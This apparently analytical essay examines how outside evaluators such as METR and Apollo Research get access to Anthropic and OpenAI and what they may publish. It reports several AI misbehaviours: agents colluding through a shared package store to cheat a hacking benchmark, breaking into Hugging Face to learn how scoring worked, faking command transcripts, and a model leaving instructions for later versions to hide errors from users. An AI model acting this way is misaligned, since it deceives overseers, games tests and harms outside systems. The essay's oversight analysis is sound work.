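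METR wants to be invited back, which could make its reviews gentler. Anthropic gave METR its greatest access a few months after the harsh review in May, which is some evidence against this worry. METR's *Updates* recorded commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR is also less likely to depend financially on any one company. But this funding does not secure access to a company's internal records, and Anthropic can still choose another reviewer.

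The most obvious danger is a developer's veto over publication. Anthropic held one over the reviews of March, May and October 2026 and never used it. For the first two, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. This is a useful protection that METR did not have in every evaluation, and it has no downside for a developer unless the developer wants to hide something. METR has said it wants companies to keep only the right to remove confidential information, and it mentions redaction but no veto when describing the November terms.

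All five reviews of Anthropic's reports concluded that the risk was low. That may well be correct, but it means METR has never had to report really bad news under this arrangement. The closest it has come was in November, when it contradicted Anthropic about the company's own threshold while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic left METR's conclusion in place but removed much of the evidence for it. If METR ever concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep using, Anthropic could dispute the finding while withholding the evidence others would need to judge who is right.

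## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In most of its earlier reviews, METR worked from documents, answers and model access that the company chose to supply. In the second half of 2026, evaluators began working on the companies' premises, where they might find evidence the companies had not thought to send.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to its offices soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days there. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

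The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent attacks a program through a known flaw and must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because their assigned flaw could not be exploited. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

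Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

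Hugging Face could see signs of an attack on its own systems, but the agents' reasons were in OpenAI's records. The investigators got about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board. This was excellent access compared with earlier evaluations, but OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not look at earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs, so their report does not explain how well OpenAI handled what the agents did.

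OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts during a third visit on 15 and 16 August.

The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the cheating and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A report written after two days could easily have understated how much one agent coordinated the others.

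Even six days was little time for so much material. If the three investigators had read every transcript during their visits, each would have had to finish about 72 very long ones a day. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using free model access worth about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a later post in which Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

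Some of the transcripts were also partly false. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. An evaluator who receives every transcript can still be misled if the model has altered them. Access to other records, such as the message board, helps because a model would have to falsify those too.

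### How OpenAI's feedback affected the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the investigation's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides agreed on wording to describe the redactions, and METR stated at the top of the report that, beyond the redactions described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR included labeled paraphrases of some of the others.

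The arrangement was fairly open, and few readers will need the other excerpts. A footnote about the editing is more troubling. METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after serious incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but METR stood by its conclusions.

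METR deserves credit for disclosing this. But emphasis and tone affect what readers remember from a long report, and METR had said OpenAI's review did not change the tone of an earlier report.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay calling for slower AI development. He proposed giving evaluators inside AI companies employee-like access and letting them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Within days, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies then signed the White House accord.

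An employee investigating a strange test result can search the company's files, read the code that produced the result and ask colleagues, normally without having to know exactly which document to request. An outside evaluator who must request each item can miss a problem because they don't know that a particular record exists. In August, Anthropic found a serious incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6 only because its staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Evaluators with an employee's access could do that kind of search themselves.

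The promise of "employee-like" access is still vague. Large companies restrict many secrets to the teams that need them, so a developer could give evaluators an employee's laptop but access to very little information. The pledges also did not specify what would happen when an important finding depended on a trade secret.

### Negotiations over what evaluators could publish

In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over evaluators' publications. The companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges, according to the account carried by The Indian Express. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

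The companies feared that evaluators could take valuable secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees observe the evaluators. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both proposals have costs. Employees may be less willing to discuss a mistake while a colleague watches on the company's behalf. Stopping one person from moving between rivals is reasonable, because people can't forget the trade secrets they have learned, but stopping whole organisations from working with rival companies would be much worse. Few groups can do this work, and such a ban could rule out comparisons like METR's study of four companies in May.

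Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Amodei's promise of no editorial control therefore applied to some evaluators but not yet to others.

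OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. In a pilot review that summer, however, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

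A company that can redact a report may, in practice, have almost as much control over it as one that must approve it. Even if the company can't change the conclusions, it can remove the facts that make them convincing. Information about how a company trains its models is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Narrowly defining what the company may redact therefore protects readers more than a general promise of editorial independence.

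Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This makes the promise of employee-like access more definite, because METR can compare its team's access with that of a specific group of employees.

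UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer who remembers an odd result from six months ago can therefore mention it even if METR has not thought to ask about it.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to justify, because customers did not agree to let METR read their data and a company needs confidential legal advice.

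Architecture, the design of the neural network, is a harder case. It is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an evaluator can learn much about a model's behaviour without it. But the design could affect how much reasoning a model does internally before it writes anything. An evaluator who relies on the chain of thought to detect deception would want to know whether a new design had made it a less complete record of the model's reasoning. Without access to the architecture, METR would have to test for this indirectly or accept the developer's assurance.

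METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including the three kinds of information that are off limits. METR can describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and publicly dispute the decision, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

These terms are much better than those METR had for its earlier work, when Anthropic often held a veto and OpenAI could block some conclusions. Under the October agreement, METR cannot restore a redacted passage, but readers should at least learn that it objected. A company that removes evidence for convenience therefore risks a public complaint from people who have read that evidence.

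Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work but overstates the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement, while a bank can neither choose nor dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic does say that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

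### Different rights for different evaluators

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval, and can publicly challenge redactions. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. METR had earlier acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to assess some chemical and biological questions. SecureBio, the evaluator best qualified to warn the public about biological weapons, therefore needs Anthropic's permission to do so, although METR can warn about misalignment without permission.

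Anthropic could let SecureBio publish its conclusions without approval and keep only a right to redact dangerous details, which would address the security risk. A trial period is understandable for an unfamiliar evaluator, especially when a careless report could help someone build a weapon, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. At that point, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

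METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models came from a project separate from the October agreement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work had begun well before the embedded evaluations. The terms also differed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

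METR used that freedom to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. This limits a right to disclose redactions, because a competitor may learn something even from the statement "we cannot tell you about a technique that speeds up research".

Anthropic's reason for its heavy redactions was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The three excluded subjects reported in October do not obviously cover that reason. If the full list of permitted redactions is close to those three, Anthropic would have to publish much more the next time METR's embedded team examines the question. But a report under the new terms could have similar gaps if the list also covers anything that could help a competitor.

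### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Each evaluator received a different selection of these resources.

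| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | What it can use | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams do; staff encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | One run, within agreed access, resources and safety arrangements |
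| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff selected by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests for the later stages of training | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves all three in advance |
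| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR chooses its own priorities within the training run and can follow up on surprising results with more searches and experiments. This freedom is valuable because a fixed list of tests would mostly find problems OpenAI already expected. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

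Studying one training run could miss dangerous behaviour that comes from an earlier stage of training or appears only after staff start using the model. OpenAI's first assignment for METR has the same narrow focus on reinforcement learning that METR had criticised in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

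Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work against the company, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users, so the first claim is a sensible place to start.

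The third claim will be hard to prove, though one clear case would disprove it. Apollo can search for known kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, and an attempt that left no record would not appear in any search. If Apollo finds nothing, the strength of that result will depend on how much internal use the records cover.

Goodfire's assignment looks less like an outside assessment than the other three do. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this resembled contract work. He also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work could still make models safer, but it is not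 a check on OpenAI in the way that Apollo's reports could be.

### Who chooses the people

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose which organisations evaluate them. Mother Jones reported that, in many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which of its staff they speak to.

A company has to vet people before giving them access to its most valuable files, and it might reasonably reject someone who is about to join a competitor. But a right to reject individuals could also let the company keep out the most persistent critic on a team, and an evaluator that wanted to keep its contract might not propose that person at all.

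OpenAI's choice of interviewees could do more damage. Apollo may suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If OpenAI leaves out the people who know about a problem, deliberately or because a manager does not realise what they know, interviewing more employees will only make the answer look better supported.

The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of why it helps to ask around. METR could not explain why so many of the agents in its data stopped early on 12 July, although it found that large parts of two separate batches had stopped at the same point. An engineer who worked on the test might know the reason immediately, but an evaluator might need several conversations to find that engineer.

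### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and another on tests, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. Both will include questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad.

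That promise is useful, but outsiders would find it hard to enforce. Almost any unflattering fact about training could also be a trade secret, which OpenAI could honestly redact. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Readers might then learn that important evidence is missing, but not whether OpenAI had a good reason to remove it.

Under an unusual term of its agreement, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it (confirms it as an official statement) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

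Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks, a fault in the scoring program rewarded a model for hiding failed steps. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still publish it, subject to redaction, if it finds the fault in the training records. Otherwise, Apollo can write only that it asked for an attestation on a matter relevant to training, that OpenAI did not give one, and that Apollo is therefore less sure of its conclusion.

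One good reason for such a rule is that employees misremember things, repeat rumours and sometimes describe another team's work badly. Another is that the public can hold OpenAI accountable for a formal statement if it later proves false, which they can't do with an anonymous remark.

But interviews are most useful when an employee knows something that the company's official account leaves out, and OpenAI has the most reason not to confirm those statements. Once OpenAI attests to a remark, it becomes a developer assurance like the ones METR received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under the rule, Apollo can publish such assurances freely, but it is much harder for Apollo to publish an employee's statement that contradicts OpenAI's account.

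Because Apollo has the right to report a refusal, OpenAI cannot completely hide a subject, but a refusal is ambiguous. The engineer might have been wrong, the lawyers might have objected to the wording, or the statement might have been true and embarrassing. Apollo could reduce the ambiguity by reporting how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined and which of the four claims each one concerned, because one refusal in forty requests would mean something different from fifteen.

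Access to documents therefore matters even more for Apollo than it would under a simpler contract, because each relevant record it can search may let it establish a fact without OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI also withholds the record as intellectual property, the public will see only an unexplained gap in place of the engineer's warning.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Mother Jones reported that many AI researchers thought the November terms fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. The magazine itself concluded that an investigation is not independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what is investigated and offers each assessor different terms. It disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism.

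Mowshowitz similarly concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September, though he thought OpenAI deserved credit for picking credible partners for valuable work. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires much less, so OpenAI could fulfil it with terms that would break Altman's pledge.

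The critics are right if the words are taken in their ordinary sense. OpenAI would not usually confine an employee on its safety team to one training run or to interviews with colleagues chosen by management. Anthropic gives general access with listed exceptions, whereas OpenAI grants access for answering a particular question, so Apollo or Transluce would have more trouble investigating an unexpected clue elsewhere in the company.

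One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that four organisations with different skills may notice more than a single team, and Goodfire's researchers can examine a model's internals in ways few other evaluators can. OpenAI also called this a first phase and promised more embedded work later. Apollo described its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights to see and disclose information. If OpenAI widens access when the four months end, the limits will look like reasonable caution. But the company has not said what would lead it to do so, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it is delaying wider access or backing away from it.

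### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in this period. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three say the company punished them for their safety work and their contact with METR.

The disagreement matters for embedded evaluation whichever account is right. An employee who shows an evaluator an internal document may be both helping a safety review and breaking a confidentiality rule, unless the company has clearly said what evaluators may see. An evaluator's contract sets out what METR or Apollo can request and publish, but an engineer who has never read it still needs to know what they can say to evaluators in informal conversation.

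Anthropic has told its employees to treat METR's team like colleagues working on alignment. That instruction is fairly simple, but employees may still be unsure what they can say, because an honest explanation of a strange result might involve the model's architecture, which is off limits. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo authorises selected employees to talk to Apollo. Anyone else who knows about a problem has to ask for permission, perhaps from the manager responsible for the problem, or keep quiet.

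California's law protects employees who report certain dangers to the Attorney General, but talking to an outside evaluator is different from making such a report. Few employees would contact the Attorney General about a puzzling test result, though they might well mention it to an evaluator working in the same office. They are less likely to do so after the company has dismissed colleagues who had been in contact with an evaluator, even if it had a legitimate reason.

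A developer could remove much of the doubt by giving all its staff a short written list of what they may discuss with evaluators, what they may not, and whom to ask about the rest. It could also promise not to punish anyone who follows the list in good faith. The company could then cite the list if an employee passed on something clearly forbidden, and an employee could cite it if dismissed for an approved conversation.

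## Proposals for what evaluators should be told

Outside evaluators work with Anthropic and OpenAI under terms that vary by contract, and no common rule sets out what a developer has to tell them. In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about risk. Other evaluators, academics and OpenAI have since made their own proposals. Most of the proposals focus more on access to the model and the company's records than on release conditions, although an evaluator who doesn't know the conditions can't tell which results would stop a launch.

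### Three levels of access

The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, information and time, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each standard.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
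| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator has full access to the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in ability, a release decision that depends on the result, or tools that protect the company's secrets during white-box tests |

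With AL1, an evaluator can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Suppose a model agrees to a forbidden request 2% of the time, and always begins with the word "Sure" when it does. An evaluator who makes the request 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the model agree. With AL2, the evaluator can make the request once and read the 2% from the probability that the model's first word is "Sure".

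An evaluator with AL3 can also retrain the model to check for a hidden ability. Failure to find the ability is then much better evidence that the model lacks it, though a better retraining method might still reveal it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for cases in which a release decision depends on the evaluation. Taken literally, that covers every pre-release test meant to inform the decision, yet they report that evaluators often get only black-box access. The levels also combine access to the model with information about it, which developers can provide separately. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it apparently had no access to the model's internals but received far more than minimal information. A developer could describe such a test more clearly by stating one level for access and another for information.

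Deeper access is risky for the developer because an evaluator who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with precautions other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the question is sensible, since someone testing refusals doesn't need to retrain the model. But evaluators may learn how much access they need only after getting a strange result, so the standard works best if they can ask for more during the test.

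The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gave developers more discretion, allowing them to involve assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer could use that wording to justify almost any amount of access.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator with deep access to a model can still depend on the company's word about everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposed a separate scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. In an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards.

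| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's statements | Something about risk across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
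| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and evidence from all relevant systems and processes | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be AAL-1 at most, because it depended on OpenAI's unverified answers. METR's later work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. If evaluators put the level at the top of each report, readers could see how much the conclusion depends on the company's honesty. A higher level means more confidence in the finding, even if the finding is that the model is dangerous.

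Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing. But they rated the best current practice, including their own, at the bottom of the scale, which makes the assessment more credible.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions stops being true. For example, if an auditor tested a model without internet access, the finding would lapse on the day the developer connected the model to the internet.

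### Proposals for evaluators inside companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by Charnock and colleagues in September 2026, proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. It says they should also get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with them. Evaluators would no longer have to prove that a document matters before seeing it, which is hard to do for a document they haven't read.

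Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Eventually, evaluators would take the worst unresolved problems to a government body. Charnock and colleagues give an example of the harm from limited access: the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not question the model involved.

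METR has a narrower, three-part proposal for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. For alignment, the evaluator analyses a developer's internal incidents and asks whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. For control, the evaluator asks whether the developer's own agents could do serious harm undetected. The third part concerns how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code.

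The proposal describes how developers could work with METR, so METR would benefit if they accepted it. The questions are still useful to any evaluator. The one about training is especially useful because a company that has trained a model to look honest will have fewer incidents to report, whether or not the model is honest.

Anthropic's stated conditions are similar. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, independence, freedom to publish, and access that includes information on how Anthropic trained its models and how its safeguards work.

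OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessors on 22 September. According to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026), the document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks does not yet meet the definition of a safety claim, because no evidence could show that it was false. OpenAI would have to break it into statements that an assessor could test.

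Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four kinds of work that OpenAI wants from assessors:

- reviewing safety cases for training, internal use and release;
- testing critical safeguards;
- measuring abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement;
- investigating serious cases of misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI proposes grey-box access for assessors who test safeguards, and some assessments could last for months. Its principles include access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, and independent, competent assessors. Developers could ask for redactions and would have time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

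It is reasonable for evaluators to give a developer time to fix a problem before publishing a finding that would help an attacker, and security researchers commonly do the same for software companies. But the public also needs to know what the evaluator originally found. METR addressed this with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 by publishing one review of the original report and another of the revised version.

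### Should evaluators know the conditions in advance?

Evaluators who know the release conditions can design tests that inform the release decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks. An evaluator who runs 300 tasks and sees no deletions can be about 95% confident that the model meets the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks without a deletion. Running only 300 would be too few, because a model with five times the permitted rate would still complete them without a deletion 22% of the time. An evaluator who has four days and doesn't know the limit could easily choose the wrong number of tasks.

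The condition also determines what to test. If a release depends on a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, an evaluator who spends all four days testing the model without the classifier will not learn whether the developer has met its condition.

OpenAI's documents support telling assessors the claims and conditions they are meant to check. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards, and assessors have to know a claim to design a test of it. In September, OpenAI added that assessors should check whether its teams had followed the conditions of a safety case, which they can't do without seeing those conditions.

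Telling the evaluator about a private pass mark also makes it harder for the developer to loosen that mark after a bad result, because someone outside the company would know.

A good argument against telling evaluators the limit is that they may steer towards a particular answer. Suppose the limit for false reports is 1%, and an evaluator checks 1,000 actions and finds 6 clear false reports and 8 doubtful ones. The rate is 0.6% if only the clear ones count and 1.4% if all of them do. An evaluator who knows the limit knows that the model would pass on the first count and fail on the second. Someone who hopes for another contract might find the doubtful cases unconvincing, while someone who distrusts the company might count them all, and both could believe they were being fair.

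Business ties make this worse. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. These ties are a good reason to agree on the counting rules before anyone sees the data, though they don't show that Accenture would skew a result.

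Evaluators may also adopt the developer's idea of what matters. METR described a mild version of this in its study of four companies, writing that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". That is an ordinary editorial decision, but the choice of core question then affects which bad news reaches the public, and a developer that supplies the question gains some influence over this.

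New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools required audits, but it appears to have defined their scope too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The paper warns that badly designed assessments could overlook the most important causes of risk or protect AI companies more than people. An evaluator who tested only a developer's stated release conditions could also overlook important causes of risk.

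Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to choose their own measures and criteria, not just confirm a company's. OpenAI has worked this way before, and in 2025 it described outside laboratories' work as "open-ended testing" in which they applied their own methods. Evaluators could protect this freedom by listing the dangers that worry them before they read the developer's conditions, then reserving perhaps a third of their time for those dangers.

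The remaining objection is that evaluators may leak what they know. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. A pass mark is not very valuable by itself, but a competitor or investor who also had interim scores and the date of the release decision could infer that a launch was about to be delayed.

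The model being tested could also find the pass mark. Evaluators increasingly use AI agents for analysis, so they need to keep the developer's briefing out of any system that the tested model can read. Apollo Research planted the document about release conditions in its experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but an evaluator could accidentally leave a real one where the model can read it.

Steering is the most serious of these objections because it could affect any close result without anyone intending it. But withholding the conditions is a poor solution, because the evaluator could not design the right test without them.

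### Blind scoring and sealed conditions

A developer could brief one evaluator fully and hire a second that is told about the model but not the pass marks. If the two reached similar results, readers would have less reason to suspect that knowing the pass marks had influenced the first evaluator's results. If they disagreed, the cause might be bias or different tests, so the two would have to share at least some tasks for the comparison to mean much.

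Using a second evaluator who doesn't know the threshold would be expensive in a field with only a few dozen organisations, and it can't work if the developer has already published the threshold. For example, everyone who tests an OpenAI model can read the definition of its Critical level. The second evaluator would be most useful for numerical limits that the developer has kept private, which are also the limits outsiders would most like it to publish.

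A cheaper method is to keep only the scorers blind. One team reads the conditions and designs the test, and other people judge individual records of the model's work without knowing how many failures are allowed or how many their colleagues have found. This works even if the limit is public, because a scorer who sees only 50 of 1,000 records can't tell whether a doubtful case would push the total over it.

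Evaluators can also hide their test questions from the developer, which prevents it from training a model on them. Google DeepMind took part in a trial with its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in which, according to its researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the partners published the method but no score for the model. An earlier demonstration in 2024, by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used a small, old model and five rows of sample data. The technique therefore still has to be proven in a full evaluation, but it would combine well with an open briefing, since the evaluator would know the release conditions without the developer knowing the questions.

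Another possibility is to reveal the conditions after the results are final. The developer gives a dated copy of its conditions to someone both sides trust, and the copy stays sealed until the evaluator has run the tests and filed the results. This prevents the developer from changing the pass mark and the evaluator from steering the results towards it. However, the evaluator may discover too late that the conditions required, say, 3,000 tasks rather than 300. A second round of tests would fix this if the schedule allowed one, but short schedules are already among evaluators' main complaints.

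On balance, developers should tell test designers the release conditions, and the designers should write down their plan and counting rules before the first result arrives. The scorers should not know the running total. Developers have a better reason to seal their own test scores than their release conditions, because an evaluator can design a good test without the scores and might be influenced by them.

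### A briefing for an invented model

Suppose Heron Labs, the invented company that released Kite, has built a successor called Plover. Heron's evaluator tested the wrong version of Kite and never learned about the 1% rule, so Heron now prepares a written briefing. Testing runs for 20 business days, from Monday 31 July to Friday 25 August 2028.

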